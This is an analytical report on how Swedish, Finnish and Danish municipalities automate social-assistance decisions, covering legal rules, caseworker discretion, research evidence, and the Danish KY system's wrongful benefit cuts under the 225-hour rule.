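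The government preferred delegation to a new kind of municipal decision because committees already knew how it worked. Delegation also meant that a municipality could not blame the software or its supplier for an unlawful decision.

Researchers on local government at Linköping University argued that the full council, rather than a committee alone, should decide whether to delegate decisions to software, because this differs in kind from delegating them to a person. Four members of the conservative Moderate Party took the same position in parliament's constitution committee in May 2022. According to Konstitutionsutskottet's *Val och beslut i kommuner och regioner*, they also wanted the source code to be public and people to be told when software had decided their case. The majority agreed with the government, which had replied that the council could set guidelines for its committees and debate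 the principles when it did so.

The committee is the right body to hold the responsibility, but it may not be able to fulfil it. Its members are politicians who have to judge whether a program follows administrative law. They also choose how many of the automated decisions are reported to them. If they choose very few, they will find it hard to notice when something has gone wrong.

### Missing guidance on social assistance

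The parliamentary ombudsmen supported the reform. In *Yttrande över betänkandet En väl fungerande ordning för val och beslutsfattande*, Lennerbrant (2021), one of the four ombudsmen, agreed that there was no reason to treat municipalities differently from state agencies. But Lennerbrant expected difficult choices about which types of case were suitable for automated decisions, and found the inquiry's guidance sparse. The inquiry gave only two examples, preschool places and permits for special transport for people with disabilities, and did not properly explain why they were suitable. Both came from a request that SKR had sent to the government in 2019. The same request listed applications for social assistance, which the inquiry did not discuss. Lennerbrant wanted the government to look at SKR's other examples too.

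The bill gave somewhat more guidance. The government wrote that automated decisions may be suitable where clear rules set out when to grant an application and the decision rests entirely on information from the applicant. Information the authority added with the applicant's approval may also be acceptable. Software can check whether a condition is met, such as residence or a certain distance, but some decisions require assessments that it can't make. One part of a case type may therefore be suitable for automation when another is not. The government did not apply this guidance to social assistance, which was Lennerbrant's main example.

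Akademikerförbundet SSR opposed the reform and wanted parliament to write some of the limits into law. The union asked for rules on when AI is unsuitable, including what the bill calls a "black list" of situations in which it is essential that someone can explain the decision. It also wanted an understandable way of showing the logic behind automated decisions.

The government refused to regulate in detail which decisions could be automated. It thought authorities and courts should draw the exact line as they applied the law, as they already did for state agencies. It also noted that parliament could still restrict automation in the laws on particular services. The SOU inquiry had earlier warned that a separate category of decisions for automation would be hard to define and might soon become outdated as technology developed.

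That is a fair objection to a list of technologies, but the union's list was about explanations. A person who can't pay the rent needs to know why the municipality refused to help, whatever kind of software it used. The courts can also draw the line only if cases reach them. Nobody can appeal an approval, and applicants who don't know that software decided their case are unlikely to ask a court whether it was allowed to.

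### Applying the rules to social assistance

Municipalities have started to turn the rules into procedures. The first question in Sundsvalls kommun's *Checklista för bedömning av automatiserat beslutsfattande*, for instance, is whether section 38 forbids the delegation. It does not forbid it for an ordinary renewal of social assistance. Caseworkers already decide such cases on the committee's behalf, and applicants can appeal through the usual process. The difficulty is the requirement that someone assess the individual's needs.

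On a strict view, this requirement rules out automated decisions altogether. Trelleborg's manager took a more permissive view, that software can rely on the caseworker's first assessment until something changes. The government's guidance fits the permissive view best for approvals and hardly at all for refusals. The table applies the guidance to the kinds of decision in the examples of Anna and Maria.

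| Decision | Can software make it? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Approve an unchanged renewal in full | Probably | The amounts follow rules, and a caseworker has accepted the rent and the plan |
| Deduct a wage that the applicant has declared | Yes | The rule is arithmetic |
| Limit the rent to the benchmark | No | Someone must judge whether the actual rent is reasonable |
| Refuse because the activity plan is missing | Probably not | The applicant may have an acceptable reason |
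| Grant or refuse money for a child's bed | No | The answer depends on what a reasonable standard of living requires |

The first row is complicated by Trelleborg's robot, which also uses information from other agencies. The government's guidance accepts this only tentatively, and only if the applicant has agreed to it. An approval can also refuse part of a claim. If Maria asks for 8,300 kronor for rent and the software allows 7,500, she receives an approval but is refused 800 kronor.

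State agencies show how to build a cautious system. At Försäkringskassan, the Social Insurance Agency, software decides claims for the benefit paid to parents who stay home with a sick child. In 2017 it handled about 61 per cent of roughly 4.4 million applications without human involvement, according to SOU's inquiry. The software can only approve claims, and a caseworker decides any that it can't approve. The Transport Agency, which automated about 97 per cent of its decisions about individuals in 2019, also sends many likely refusals to staff, but it lets software revoke a commercial transport licence when the holder has no registered vehicle. Trelleborg went further than Försäkringskassan by letting its robot refuse people who had no activity plan, even though mistakes have worse consequences in social assistance.

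### What the 2025 Act changes

In 2022 the government pointed out that parliament could regulate automation in the laws on particular services. The Social Services Act of 2025 did not settle whether software may decide about social assistance, though it was an obvious opportunity to do so. The act kept the open-ended tests, including what counts as a reasonable standard of living and as an acceptable reason for not being available for work, so the 2022 analysis still largely applies.

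The legal question is hardest when children are involved. The previous Social Services Act required that children have the chance to give their views on matters that concerned them. SOU's inquiry doubted that a municipality could take those views into account unless a human made the decision. Children kept the right to be heard under the new Act. They make up about 30 per cent of the people in households that receive assistance. If a parent's renewal counts as a matter that concerns the child, the inquiry's argument could rule out automated decisions for all these families. A municipality might reply that a child has nothing to comment on in a month when nothing has changed. That is reasonable for the fixed amounts in the norm, but not for a decision about the child's bed.

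The later amendments make approvals easier to automate, but they also make it more tempting to automate refusals. The stricter test for granting support above the norm will leave less to judge in an ordinary approval. The new activity requirement, however, gives municipalities more grounds for refusing support. Software can easily record that someone missed an activity, but a caseworker still has to find out why.

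### Denmark

Denmark has no general law on automated decisions. Parliament regulates them in the laws on particular benefits and authorities, and ordinary administrative law covers the rest. Since July 2018, Danish ministries have had to consider whether authorities can administer new legislation digitally, which usually means writing clear rules with objective criteria. Lawmakers can thus remove some of the need for judgment before anyone writes the software. Denmark's fixed rates of cash assistance suit this approach better than Sweden's test of a reasonable standard of living.

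Some decisions still require judgment, and Danish administrative law restricts what a program can do in them. If a law requires an authority to judge each case individually, the authority may not replace that judgment with a fixed rule. Lawyers call this the ban on *skøn under regel*, or putting discretion under a rule. The ban is much older than the software, but it applies to a threshold in a program just as it does to a written instruction to staff.

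The legal dispute is over Article 22 of the GDPR. On a narrow reading, it covers only decisions that involve profiling, so an authority that calculates a benefit from fixed rules needs no special permission. On a broad reading, any decision that software makes alone and that has legal effects needs support in law and safeguards, and someone has to check whether the law on each benefit provides them. Lawyers have also disagreed about whether Article 22 is a ban or only gives people a right to object. In the SCHUFA ruling, the Court treated it as a ban that applies even if nobody objects, but did not choose between the narrow and broad readings.

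The Danish approach lets parliament fit the rules to each benefit. It also makes it hard for an applicant to find out whether the authority was allowed to let software decide.

### Finland

Finland chose a general statute after national institutions had objected to automated decisions that agencies were already making. *Automatiskt beslutsfattande* (2021), a presentation by the Finnish municipalities' association Kommunförbundet, lists the constitutional law committee's statements in 2017 and 2019, on cases that included the Migration Agency, and the parliamentary ombudsman's 2019 decision on the tax authority. A justice ministry working group was meant to propose general legislation during 2021. The new rules took effect on 1 May 2023, mainly as additions to the Administrative Procedure Act.

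An authority may decide a case automatically if it has considered in advance what such cases involve and found nothing that requires individual judgment. It may also do so when a case requires judgment, provided an official has made that part of the assessment. The software must then follow rules that people have written in advance based on the law, which excludes a learned model that works out its own criteria from past decisions.

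The Finnish rules also require that people can ask the authority to review an automated decision free of charge, unless the decision gave them what they asked for. A human has to handle the request. The authority must also tell people that it decided their case automatically. In Sweden, the legal organisation Centrum för rättvisa asked for similar rights to notice and review. The government rejected a special right to review because the Administrative Procedure Act already had rules on correcting and changing decisions.

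Under these rules, a Finnish authority could divide the work much as Trelleborg did, with an official judging whether someone is available for work and software doing the rest. But the result would still be an automated decision, and the authority could not avoid the required safeguards by calling the software "decision support". A refusal based on a missing follow-up date would be lawful only if the missing date left nothing to judge, or if an official had first looked into why it was missing.

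Finland has thus written into law a limit on automation that the Swedish government preferred to leave to practice, and the Finnish law doesn't list technologies or types of case. Each authority must still judge for itself what requires discretion. If it overlooks the discretion in a rule, it will conclude that software can apply the rule, and it will repeat the mistake in every case until someone asks for a review.

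## What automation changed for caseworkers and applicants

Supporters of automation hope it will make social assistance decisions more uniform, and critics fear it will make them harsher. Judging either claim requires knowing how caseworkers decided before automation. Swedish researchers have measured this unusually well by giving caseworkers the same invented applications and comparing their answers.

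### How much caseworkers disagree

*A safety net for all?* (Bergmark and Stranz, 2023) combined three surveys of this kind, from 1994, 2003–04 and 2018, which 1,337 staff answered in total. The researchers visited each welfare office, gathered the staff who assessed applications and handed out a questionnaire. At least 80 per cent took part in each survey. The questionnaire described applicants' incomes, costs and circumstances, and the staff decided whether to approve each application and how much to pay.

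| Applicant | Approved 1994 | Approved 2003–04 | Approved 2018 | Chance that two caseworkers disagree, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single mother at home with a baby, who also has a four-year-old | 98% | 95% | 93% | 13% |
| The same mother seven months later, working part-time by choice | 59% | 14% | 19% | 31% |
| Man of 22 who left his job for a six-month holiday | 42% | 13% | 14% | 24% |
| Man of 35 with health problems, whose sick note has expired | – | 92% | 81% | 31% |
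| Man of 22 who has not applied for jobs and may have a substance abuse problem | – | 60% | 53% | 50% |
| Woman of 18 who has left school and lives with her mother | – | 73% | 74% | 38% |

The last column is calculated from the 2018 approval rates. If 53 per cent of caseworkers approve an application and 47 per cent refuse it, two caseworkers picked at random will disagree 2 × 0.53 × 0.47 ≈ 50 per cent of the time. Some of this disagreement comes from differences between municipalities, but earlier studies that Bergmark and Stranz cite also found large differences within the same office. Those studies linked the differences within offices to things like the caseworker's gender, experience and opinions about social assistance.

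The amounts varied too. In 2018 the caseworkers who approved the single mother's first application gave her 4,789 kronor on average, but the amounts ranged from 434 to 15,050. They varied this much even though this was the case the caseworkers agreed on most, and most of the calculation should be arithmetic. A program would at least have given her the same sum every time.

A program would do less to reduce the largest disagreements, which are mostly about whether someone has done enough to support themselves. In Trelleborg, a caseworker decides this at a meeting, and the robot uses that decision. If one caseworker accepts the young man's reasons for not applying for jobs and another does not, the robot will calculate correctly from either decision.

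The surveys also show that practice can change a lot without any software. Approvals for the mother who worked part-time fell from 59 to 14 per cent in about ten years. Bergmark and Stranz suggest several reasons. Unemployment was above ten per cent in 1994, so caseworkers may have been less inclined to blame people for being out of work. Caseworkers also had heavier workloads then and less time to examine each application.

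The most important reason may be the national norm, which the government introduced in 1998 to set a minimum and make municipalities more alike. The norm covered fewer items than the previously recommended standard, and municipalities were supposed to assess the remaining needs themselves. Most didn't, so the minimum became the maximum in practice. In most cases, no local political decision recorded this change, which came nearly two decades before Trelleborg's robot.

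Bergmark and Stranz conclude that differences between caseworkers have also grown, but their figures only partly support this. Relative to the average, the amounts for the single mother's two applications were more spread out in 2018 than in 1994, while those for the man back from his holiday were less spread out. In the three cases added later, the spread fell between 2003–04 and 2018.

These surveys are limited because a caseworker filling in a questionnaire can't phone the applicant, and because the three surveys did not cover exactly the same municipalities. But the fall in approvals since 1994 is too large to dismiss, and it remained when the researchers controlled for municipality and for caseworkers' age, gender, education and position.

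### Decisions before and after the robot

The best evidence on outcomes under RPA comes from *Automatisering av ekonomiskt bistånd* (Stranz, Germundsson and colleagues, 2024), which examined 800 real cases from four medium-sized municipalities, half from before each municipality introduced RPA and half from after. Decisions were far less generous afterwards, especially for costs outside the national norm. Asking for such costs also strongly predicted refusal. But the study found no significant relation between the use of RPA and the outcome.

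These results can both be true because one compares two periods, while the other compares applications that staff handled with the robot's help to those they handled without it. If a municipality became stricter with all applicants when it introduced the robot, decisions would differ between the periods even though the robot made no difference to any particular application.

*Automating social assistance* (Germundsson and Stranz, 2024) also used 800 applications from four municipalities. It was part of the same research effort, so it is not independent confirmation. It found that use of the robot varied with applicants' age, country of birth and time on assistance, and that financially vulnerable groups received a disproportionate share of the less generous decisions. The researchers blame the way offices reorganised their work to introduce RPA, which they think conflicted with the duty to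 judge each case individually.

That explanation is plausible, but a before-and-after comparison can't separate the robot's effect from that of other changes at the same time, such as new guidelines, new managers or a different mix of applicants. The vignette surveys show that caseworkers can become much stricter for reasons unrelated to robots. To distinguish the robot's effect from the reorganisation's, researchers would need to follow similar municipalities that reorganised without buying a robot, and others that did neither.

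Automation may also have made decisions stricter by freeing up caseworkers' time, as it was meant to. An earlier analysis by Stranz, which Bergmark and Stranz discuss, found that municipalities where each caseworker had many cases tended to make more generous decisions. If a robot saves caseworkers time, they may spend some of it looking harder at the requests it can't handle, including those for costs above the norm, where decisions became stricter. Nobody seems to have tested this.

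The lack of a significant relation also does not prove that the robot itself was harmless. Suppose caseworkers approve 80 per cent of applications, and handled 200 of the later applications with the robot and 200 without it. Chance alone could then produce a gap of nearly eight percentage points. A robot that reduced approvals by five points would probably go unnoticed in this sample, although that reduction would matter a great deal to applicants.

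There is limited evidence that automation made decisions more uniform. The Stockholm University project was designed to study variation in decisions as well as approval rates, but Stranz and colleagues do not report more uniform decisions among their main findings. A robot very likely calculates more consistently than a large group of people, but applicants in similar situations may not receive more similar amounts than before, because caseworkers still handle the parts on which they disagree.

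### Where discretion goes

The most favourable account of how automation affects discretion comes from Trelleborg. In *Digital Discretion*, Ranerup and Zinner Henriksen (2022) returned to the municipality, which they had studied earlier, and asked how people and software now shared the work of judging. They searched their material for signs of nine benefits that technology is supposed to bring to public decisions, such as fair and uniform treatment, accountability and lower costs, and for counterarguments. They concluded that digitalisation had been good for caseworkers' use of discretion, mainly by supporting ethical, democratic and professional values.

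They also argued that it no longer made sense to ask whether a person or a machine was deciding, because the two worked as a hybrid. This describes the process in Trelleborg fairly well, but it makes it harder to tell who is responsible for a decision, since an applicant can't ask a hybrid to explain its reasons.

The conclusion is based on interviews with two politicians, three managers and two caseworkers, along with documents and the researchers' own test of the application form. The researchers again interviewed no applicants, and left the effect on the fairness and uniformity of decisions to future research. The study is therefore good evidence that the staff felt they could still use their judgment, but weaker evidence that the judgments improved.

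Interviews elsewhere show how some discretion moves to the people who write the rules. *Tekniken är den enkla biten* (Svensson, 2019) draws on 26 interviews with politicians, managers, project leaders and caseworkers in ten municipalities, some with a robot and some without. Akademikerförbundet SSR, the union that opposed Trelleborg's robot, co-funded the research because its members were worried about automation, though the report includes many positive findings.

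Municipalities usually built their robots much as Trelleborg did, by recording what caseworkers did and turning each step into a rule. Staff then compared the result with local guidelines and binding regulations. In some places the municipality's lawyer took part. Politicians were mostly not involved. Those Svensson interviewed supported automation in general but said they knew too little about either technology or social work to direct it, and in some municipalities the decision to automate had not even been theirs.

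This gives a small group a surprising amount of power. Suppose a caseworker has always accepted phone bills of up to 300 kronor without asking questions. That habit affects only the caseworker's own applicants until a developer records it as a rule, which then applies to every applicant in the municipality. Later caseworkers may not know that the limit began as one person's rule of thumb.

Suppliers also gained influence. Four companies dominated the market for case management systems, and some managers felt "kidnapped" because they couldn't control which functions their supplier developed or when. Staff mentioned contracts lasting 10 to 20 years. Several municipalities found that the work went better after the supplier replaced its contact person with someone who understood social services.

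A badly worded question on the online form can also affect the outcome before any caseworker has seen the application. It is therefore useful to treat application platforms and robots as participants in casework alongside social workers and clients, as *Digital infrastruktur och socialtjänstens myndighetsutövning i Sverige* (2024) does. Staff told Svensson that unclear instructions had repeatedly led applicants to enter the wrong information. If the robot couldn't use an answer, it stopped and a caseworker had to ask for more details. If the answer was wrong but plausible, the robot calculated the wrong amount, and staff would find the error only if they happened to check that application.

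Maria, the invented applicant from earlier, could easily make such a mistake. Her rent of 8,300 kronor might already include 300 for electricity, while the form asks for rent and electricity separately without mentioning this situation. If she enters both figures, she receives 300 kronor too much. If she leaves out a cost because she can't find a suitable box, she receives too little. The robot would detect nothing unusual in either application.

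Staff also use discretion in choosing which applications to check. Some municipalities began by picking people whose finances looked unusual or whom a caseworker suspected, and switched to random checks as the number of applicants grew. Random checks treat people more equally. Targeted checks may find more errors, but they also preserve any prejudices caseworkers already had. Staff debated which method to use, and a committee of politicians could make that decision without knowing anything about programming.

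### Time saved, and how offices used it

Many caseworkers were pleased with the changes. Applicants who could log in and follow their case no longer had to phone to ask whether their documents had arrived or when the money would come, and caseworkers valued working without interruptions. In a few municipalities, staff told Svensson they now handled twice as many cases and made decisions much faster. Where managers had set clear goals and worked on the changes for a long time, caseworkers said meetings no longer had to be about money, which gave them a chance to do social work.

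Much of this gain came from the online application. Some municipalities gained little from it because their form did not connect to the case management system, so staff printed out the applications and typed them in again. Robots created extra work as long as they kept stopping. Since people apply only once a month, staff also had to wait a month to see whether a correction had worked.

Two small municipalities, given the pseudonyms Västerby and Sydstad, used the time they saved in opposite ways. In Västerby, where the software proposed decisions, each caseworker handled 150 to 170 households, compared with perhaps 30 in some other municipalities. Caseworkers stopped meeting applicants, and job coaches took over the meetings. The coaches liked having more time with people and not having to discuss their finances. Caseworkers liked deciding in peace, without facing angry or upset applicants.

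Sydstad wanted its caseworkers to spend 30 per cent of their time in contact with clients. They did get more time, but mostly because they had stopped routinely asking for receipts and other documents. The software there only moved applications into the case management system, and one caseworker thought it had made no difference. Managers also expected caseworkers to meet every client once a month. A caseworker who thought some people needed a meeting only every third month could not act on that judgment.

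More time for meetings did not always mean more discretion. In Västerby, much of the discretion moved from caseworkers to job coaches, whose task was to get people into work. In Sydstad, caseworkers had more contact with clients but less say over when it took place, and they complained that nobody had explained what the extra meetings were for.

Elsewhere, the time saved sometimes did not go to social work. Staff told Svensson that vacant posts had gone unfilled, or that the social work automation was supposed to make room for had stopped developing. In *Automatisering*, an article based on interviews with supervisors, project managers and caseworkers, Svensson concluded that robots can increase efficiency and free resources, but carry a significant risk of eroding social work. Both conclusions seem right. What happens to the time depends on the budget, and a municipality under financial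 pressure can find another use for an unfilled post.

Staff satisfaction should also be interpreted with some caution. Managers in the municipalities that had come furthest with automation said that the employees who remained were those who enjoyed the new way of working. In some places every employee had to reapply for a job. Interviews with the remaining staff will therefore give a better impression than interviews with everyone who worked there before.

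### When casework adapts to the software

A robot can act only on structured information and needs a rule for everything it does. Social assistance work does not naturally take that form, so an office that buys a robot has to divide the work into steps the robot can carry out. This can change what caseworkers do even in cases the robot does not handle.

Nora Germundsson, the social work researcher at Stockholm University who has followed this process most closely, interviewed people involved with RPA nationally and locally for *Configuring Social Assistance* (2024). They generally presented it as a simple technology that would free caseworkers from administration to help people support themselves. But those who had to introduce it described a difficult process with modest results. Because the national organisations treated the technology as simple, they could leave the practical problems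 to the municipalities. The municipalities then came under pressure to organise their casework around the few tasks the robot could do.

Maria's request for a new bed shows how this might happen. Before automation, one caseworker reads her whole application and sees the bed, the money from her sister and her daughter's situation together. To let a robot handle part of the work, the office separates the regular items from everything else. The robot calculates the norm, rent and benefits, and the request for the bed goes into a queue with whatever is left over. Another caseworker opens it and looks up the guideline on furniture. If the guideline allows a bed only when someone moves into a first home, the caseworker refuses. Families now find it harder to replace a broken bed, although each step was reasonable and nobody decided to make it harder.

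*Reducing administration?* (Germundsson, Stranz and Bergmark, 2024) draws on group interviews with caseworkers in four municipalities that used robotic process automation. Staff said that their offices had reorganised the work and that they had begun to take a more instrumental approach to clients' situations. The paper concludes that the technology did not automatically make decisions faster and fairer. Breaking casework into separate tasks made it easier to automate but fit poorly with a law that requires professionals to judge each individual's situation.

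In the dissertation *Configuring Casework* (2025), Germundsson argues that if a decision is just a matter of "finding out" whether someone qualifies, it makes sense to give it to a program that follows if-then rules. Once an office has organised its work around that assumption, caseworkers have fewer opportunities to show that it is wrong. They spend their time completing the information the program needs, and less often consider what the applicant requires for a reasonable standard of living.

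This is drift in casework practice, and it fits the finding that refusals became more common for costs outside the norm. But the two pieces of evidence come largely from the same research project, and we can't tell from interviews how much caseworkers' approach had changed before the robot was introduced.

Some of this change certainly came before automation. The national norm had become a maximum years earlier, and many of the municipalities in Svensson's study had already moved social assistance from social services to a labour market department. The robot may therefore have entrenched an existing view of casework more than it created a new one. That would still matter, because an informal habit is easier to abandon than a process that a municipality has paid a supplier to build.

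Some of these divisions of work are defensible. In Västerby, both caseworkers and job coaches found their roles clearer once the same person no longer had to check people's finances and encourage them. A specialist in furniture requests might also be more consistent than a generalist. Dividing the work is harder to defend when needs only become visible to someone who looks at the whole family, and the law does not let a municipality ignore those needs because neither of two departments handles them.

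Bergmark and Stranz also note that attempts to control caseworkers can instead increase their discretion and make it harder to supervise, because caseworkers faced with complicated needs may disregard detailed rules. This can still happen with a robot as long as a person makes the final decision. For instance, a caseworker could record the cost of Maria's bed under a different heading that the robot accepts. That might help Maria, but it would leave the municipality with misleading records, and a family whose caseworker didn't know the trick would get no bed.

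### Do caseworkers reject the proposals?

No published study appears to have measured how often Swedish caseworkers reject a robot's proposed decision on social assistance. This is a serious gap because nearly every municipality that automated chose decision support, and the argument for decision support depends on caseworkers being able and willing to reject the robot's proposals.

The indirect evidence is mixed. In Svensson's interviews, caseworkers and the assistants who worked with the robot worried that it would make mistakes and liked to double-check it. Some still asked for receipts and details of income even though their municipality had decided to trust applicants. This suggests that they did not accept everything blindly. But the checking took up some of the time the robot was supposed to save, and managers treated it as an old habit that staff needed to unlearn. A municipality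 can hardly rely on these checks as its main safeguard while encouraging staff to trust the system.

The workload in Västerby also does not show whether caseworkers review proposals properly. A caseworker with 160 households and about 160 working hours a month has about an hour per household for everything, including appeals, incomplete applications and internal meetings. That is enough time to review a proposal properly if the caseworker thinks it worthwhile.

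Before automation, assistants in some offices did the calculation and left a printed proposal for the social worker to approve. These assistants told Svensson that the robot had changed very little for the social workers, who still received a proposal. Social workers may have approved the assistants' proposals without much thought too. But an assistant could mention anything odd they found in an application, whereas a robot detects only what someone has programmed it to look for.

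Even a measured rejection rate would be hard to interpret. If caseworkers reject one proposal in a hundred, the robot may be very good or the caseworkers may be inattentive. The vignette surveys could help distinguish the two. In 2018, 53 per cent of staff approved the application from the young man who had not applied for jobs. Researchers could show caseworkers the same case with a robot's proposal to refuse it. If the caseworkers judged the case for themselves, about half should reject the proposal. If only a tenth did, the proposal would clearly have influenced caseworkers' decisions. The experiment would be cheap because the cases and the human answers already exist.

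Planting errors in ordinary proposals would test whether caseworkers notice a wrong amount. They might not always do so, since officials in Denmark approved wrongful benefit cuts that their shared system had produced.

### Applicants

Researchers have studied staff far more than applicants. Svensson wanted to include applicants' experiences but did not have time in a one-year project. Staff believed applicants felt calmer when they could follow their cases online. This is quite likely for someone waiting for rent money, but it is still a caseworker's impression.

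Nordesjö and Scaramuzzino (2025) argue in *The distant, the capable and trustworthy, and the digitally skilled* that automation helps to create the client roles listed in the title, as well as processing clients. These roles are easy to recognise in the municipalities described above. People in Västerby apply to a caseworker they never meet. Municipalities trust applicants to report their income correctly without sending in receipts, and expect them to manage an online form.

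Many people are better off when a municipality stops asking for their bank statements every month. Sending them to a stranger is unpleasant, and dropping the requirement shows some respect. Applicants who don't understand the form benefit less from this trust, because a mistake may now go unnoticed until it has affected the payment. In Svensson's study, the share of applicants who used the online service ranged from 30 to 85 per cent across municipalities. Many municipalities said the share had stopped growing, even though caseworkers had helped people apply online.

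Few applicants knew that software was involved. When Svensson surveyed all Swedish municipalities in 2019, only one clearly told people that it used automated processing and explained how it handled their information. An applicant who suspects a mistake would look for it in different places depending on whether a person or a program did the calculation. This is true even if a caseworker still made the decision, as the other municipalities with a robot could have argued.

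The general public is not much better informed. *Can Automation Increase Quality of Government?* (Sundberg, Wihlborg and Denk, 2025) uses a national survey that 1,801 people, half of those eligible, answered in autumn 2024. State agencies had been making millions of automated decisions for years by then, but 77 per cent of respondents said they were not aware that computers make some decisions in the public sector.

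People also distinguished between types of decision. About 77 per cent thought it appropriate for computers to decide on tax returns, but only 29 per cent thought so about social assistance, which the survey called income support. Their reasons were not simply hostility to computers:

| If computers decide on income support, there will be... | Share who agree |
|---|---|
| more impartial decisions | 67% |
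| more legally secure decisions | 46% |
| less consideration of people's situation | 75% |
| less transparent decisions | 69% |
| more work for the individual | 47% |

Like the researchers, most respondents thus expected automation to bring more equal treatment but less attention to individual circumstances. Sundberg and colleagues point out that the answers might have been different if the questions had mentioned AI or robots instead of computers, and that it is unclear how much respondents drew on personal experience. Very few can have done so, because only about two per cent of Swedish adults receive social assistance in a given year. The sample probably included fewer than forty recipients, even if they were as likely to answer as everyone else. The survey is useful evidence about whether the public would accept automated decisions, but it can't replace a survey of applicants.

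In their research on social assistance in Finland, Tuomola and Saikkonen argue that officials need a comprehensive assessment of each person's circumstances to determine what that person needs and is entitled to. They see the move to digital contact and the reduction in professional judgment as changing social assistance across welfare states. In their view, a truthfully completed form is not enough. An official who talked to Maria could find out that her daughter had stopped going to school, which the monthly form would not show.

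## How Denmark's shared benefit system wrongly cut payments

Between 2016 and 2023, Danish municipalities wrongly cut the benefits of thousands of people under the 225-hour rule. Two faults in their shared benefit system, KY, contributed to this. KY sent letters announcing cuts that nobody had considered, and officials confirmed the cuts when people did not reply. In other cases, KY reduced the payment before any official had made a decision.

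The fullest account is *Borgere blev trukket i kontanthjælp på grund af mangler ved it-system* (2023), a statement by the parliamentary ombudsman (Folketingets Ombudsmand), who opened an investigation in June 2022 after media reports. KL, the association of Danish municipalities, and KOMBIT, the municipalities' shared IT organisation, both play a large part in it. KOMBIT was in charge of developing the shared benefit system, KY, and the company Netcompany supplied it. The first municipality started using parts of KY in June 2020, and the last ones switched in November 2021.

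### The rule and its exemption

Denmark introduced the 225-hour rule in October 2016 to encourage people on benefits to take small jobs. It covered people who had received cash assistance for a total of at least a year within three years. If they had not done 225 hours (about six weeks full-time) of ordinary, unsubsidised work in the past 12 months, the municipality reduced their benefit. In 2023 an unmarried person on the highest rate lost 1,090 kroner a month, and a person on a lower rate lost 544. In a married couple on benefits, one spouse could lose the whole benefit.

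The rule exempted people whose capacity for work was too limited for an ordinary job. A caseworker at the job centre had to use discretion to decide whether a person could currently do ordinary work, regardless of whether anyone was likely to hire them. The caseworker also had to keep reviewing the exemption, because the rule would apply again if the person recovered.

The municipality had to warn a person at least six months before a cut and send a hearing letter (*partshøring*) at least one month before it. The hearing letter tells the person what the authority intends to decide and invites a reply. An official then had to make the decision and send it to the person before the cut took effect. KY sent the warning and the hearing letter automatically, but officials in the benefit office had to send the decision themselves.

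### How an end date became a reason to cut

The first fault began when STAR, the national labour market agency, required job centres to register an end date for every exemption. In an invented example, Jens is unmarried and has a bad back and depression. In March a caseworker judges that he can't do ordinary work and exempts him from the rule. The caseworker has to enter an end date and chooses 31 August, expecting to have met Jens again by then.

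1. The job centre's system sends the end date to KY.
2. In July, KY calculates that Jens will come under the rule again on 1 September and that he has no working hours. It automatically sends him a hearing letter about a cut from that date.
3. Jens does not reply. He knows that the job centre has exempted him, and he finds the letter hard to follow.
4. KY creates a task for an official in the benefit office. The official sees that the exemption ends on 31 August, that Jens has no hours and that he has not objected, and confirms the cut.
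5. On 1 September his benefit falls by 1,090 kroner a month, although his back is no better.

Nobody has judged whether Jens can work from September. The caseworker assessed his health in March, and the official checked only whether the records supported a cut. Yet each step is easy to defend. People recover, so it makes sense for an exemption to have an end date. KY has to use the dates in its records. The official relies on the job centre, which knows more about Jens's health, and the hearing letter gives Jens a chance to correct any mistake.

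In the job centre, the date was an entry that STAR required, or at most a reminder to look at the case again, but in KY it was the day the person lost the right to a full benefit. Once software acted on this data field, the rule drifted, so that a sick person's exemption lapsed unless someone renewed it, although no politician had decided that it should.

Job centres often failed to renew exemptions in time. In an audit for STAR of how municipalities handled the rule, the accounting firm BDO looked at 87 expired exemptions. Caseworkers had considered whether to extend the exemption in only 40 per cent of these cases. Only three of the 20 audited municipalities had a routine that reminded caseworkers before an exemption ran out.

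But KY cannot have caused all the wrongful cuts. STAR noticed at the end of 2020 that most municipalities seemed to have cut the benefits of unmarried people who were exempt, and many municipalities had not yet started using KY. According to Beskæftigelsesministeriet's *Status i 225-timerssagen om uretmæssig nedsættelse af hjælpen til ugifte* (2022), a letter from the employment minister to parliament, the errors went back to October 2016, nearly four years before the first municipality adopted KY. The previous benefit system had also automated much of the process, so it may have had the same weakness. Nobody seems to have published a breakdown of the cases by system.

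STAR learned only in March 2022 that KY could be sending hearing letters to exempt people. The Ministry of Employment told parliament that municipalities should not send such letters to people currently exempt. In STAR's view, requiring exempt people to respond to keep their benefit went against the intention of the law.

As a crude first remedy, KL suggested in May 2022 that municipalities could enter an end date far in the future, so that no exemption would lapse before a caseworker had considered it. This changed the meaning of the date again, because its only purpose was now to stop KY from acting, not to estimate when someone might recover. STAR dropped the requirement for an end date in June, and KOMBIT added a workaround to KY in October.

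It did reduce the risk, because a person now keeps the money when a caseworker forgets to review their exemption. BDO found that half of the current exemptions in its sample ran for more than 12 months or had no end date, compared with 11 per cent of earlier ones. The auditors warned that exemptions might now last too long, but the cost of that falls on public funds instead of on people who are too ill to work.

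### How KY cut payments without a decision

Jens got a decision from an official, but under the second fault he might not have. After the hearing letter, KY created a task for an official to make a decision and write to the person. When the date for the cut arrived, KY reduced the payment whether or not the official had completed the task. Some people therefore lost money before they received a decision, and others never received a decision or the appeal instructions that should have come with it.

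In January 2023 STAR told KL that a cut was valid only if the municipality had made a decision and told the person about it. A cut without a decision was therefore unlawful even if the person had worked too few hours.

KY's timing made this worse. Municipalities told the auditors that KY created the task only at the start of the month in which the cut took effect. The delay was probably because a person might reach 225 hours in the last few weeks, and KY needed all the wages to count them. But even an official who did the task on the day it appeared would be too late. The task was also hard to tell apart from KY's other recalculation tasks. KOMBIT later gave these tasks clearer names and made them appear about 14 days before the cut.

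KOMBIT had known before the launch that the 225-hour process was difficult. In a letter to municipal managers, KOMBIT (2023) explained that a user test in 2019 had shown that KY did not support the process correctly. KOMBIT then redesigned it with several municipalities. In spring 2022, after pandemic extensions and exemptions had run out, KOMBIT found that the process was still deficient. The extensions may have hidden the problem, because fewer people would have reached the date for a cut. KL's *Opfølgning på systemunderstøttelse af 225-timersreglen* (2023) passed on KOMBIT's explanation that the automatic cut was a design error that extensive testing had not caught.

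KL also argued in *Systemunderstøttelse af 225-timersreglen* (2023) that municipalities could follow the law as long as they used KY correctly. This is hard to accept for the period when KY created the task too late. It is more plausible after 29 September 2022, when KOMBIT sent all municipalities a workaround and a recorded webinar about it. But KOMBIT also said it was impossible to deactivate the automatic cut, so lawful decisions depended on officials in 98 municipalities completing every task on time. In January 2023 KOMBIT was still asking municipalities to confirm that they had adopted the workaround.

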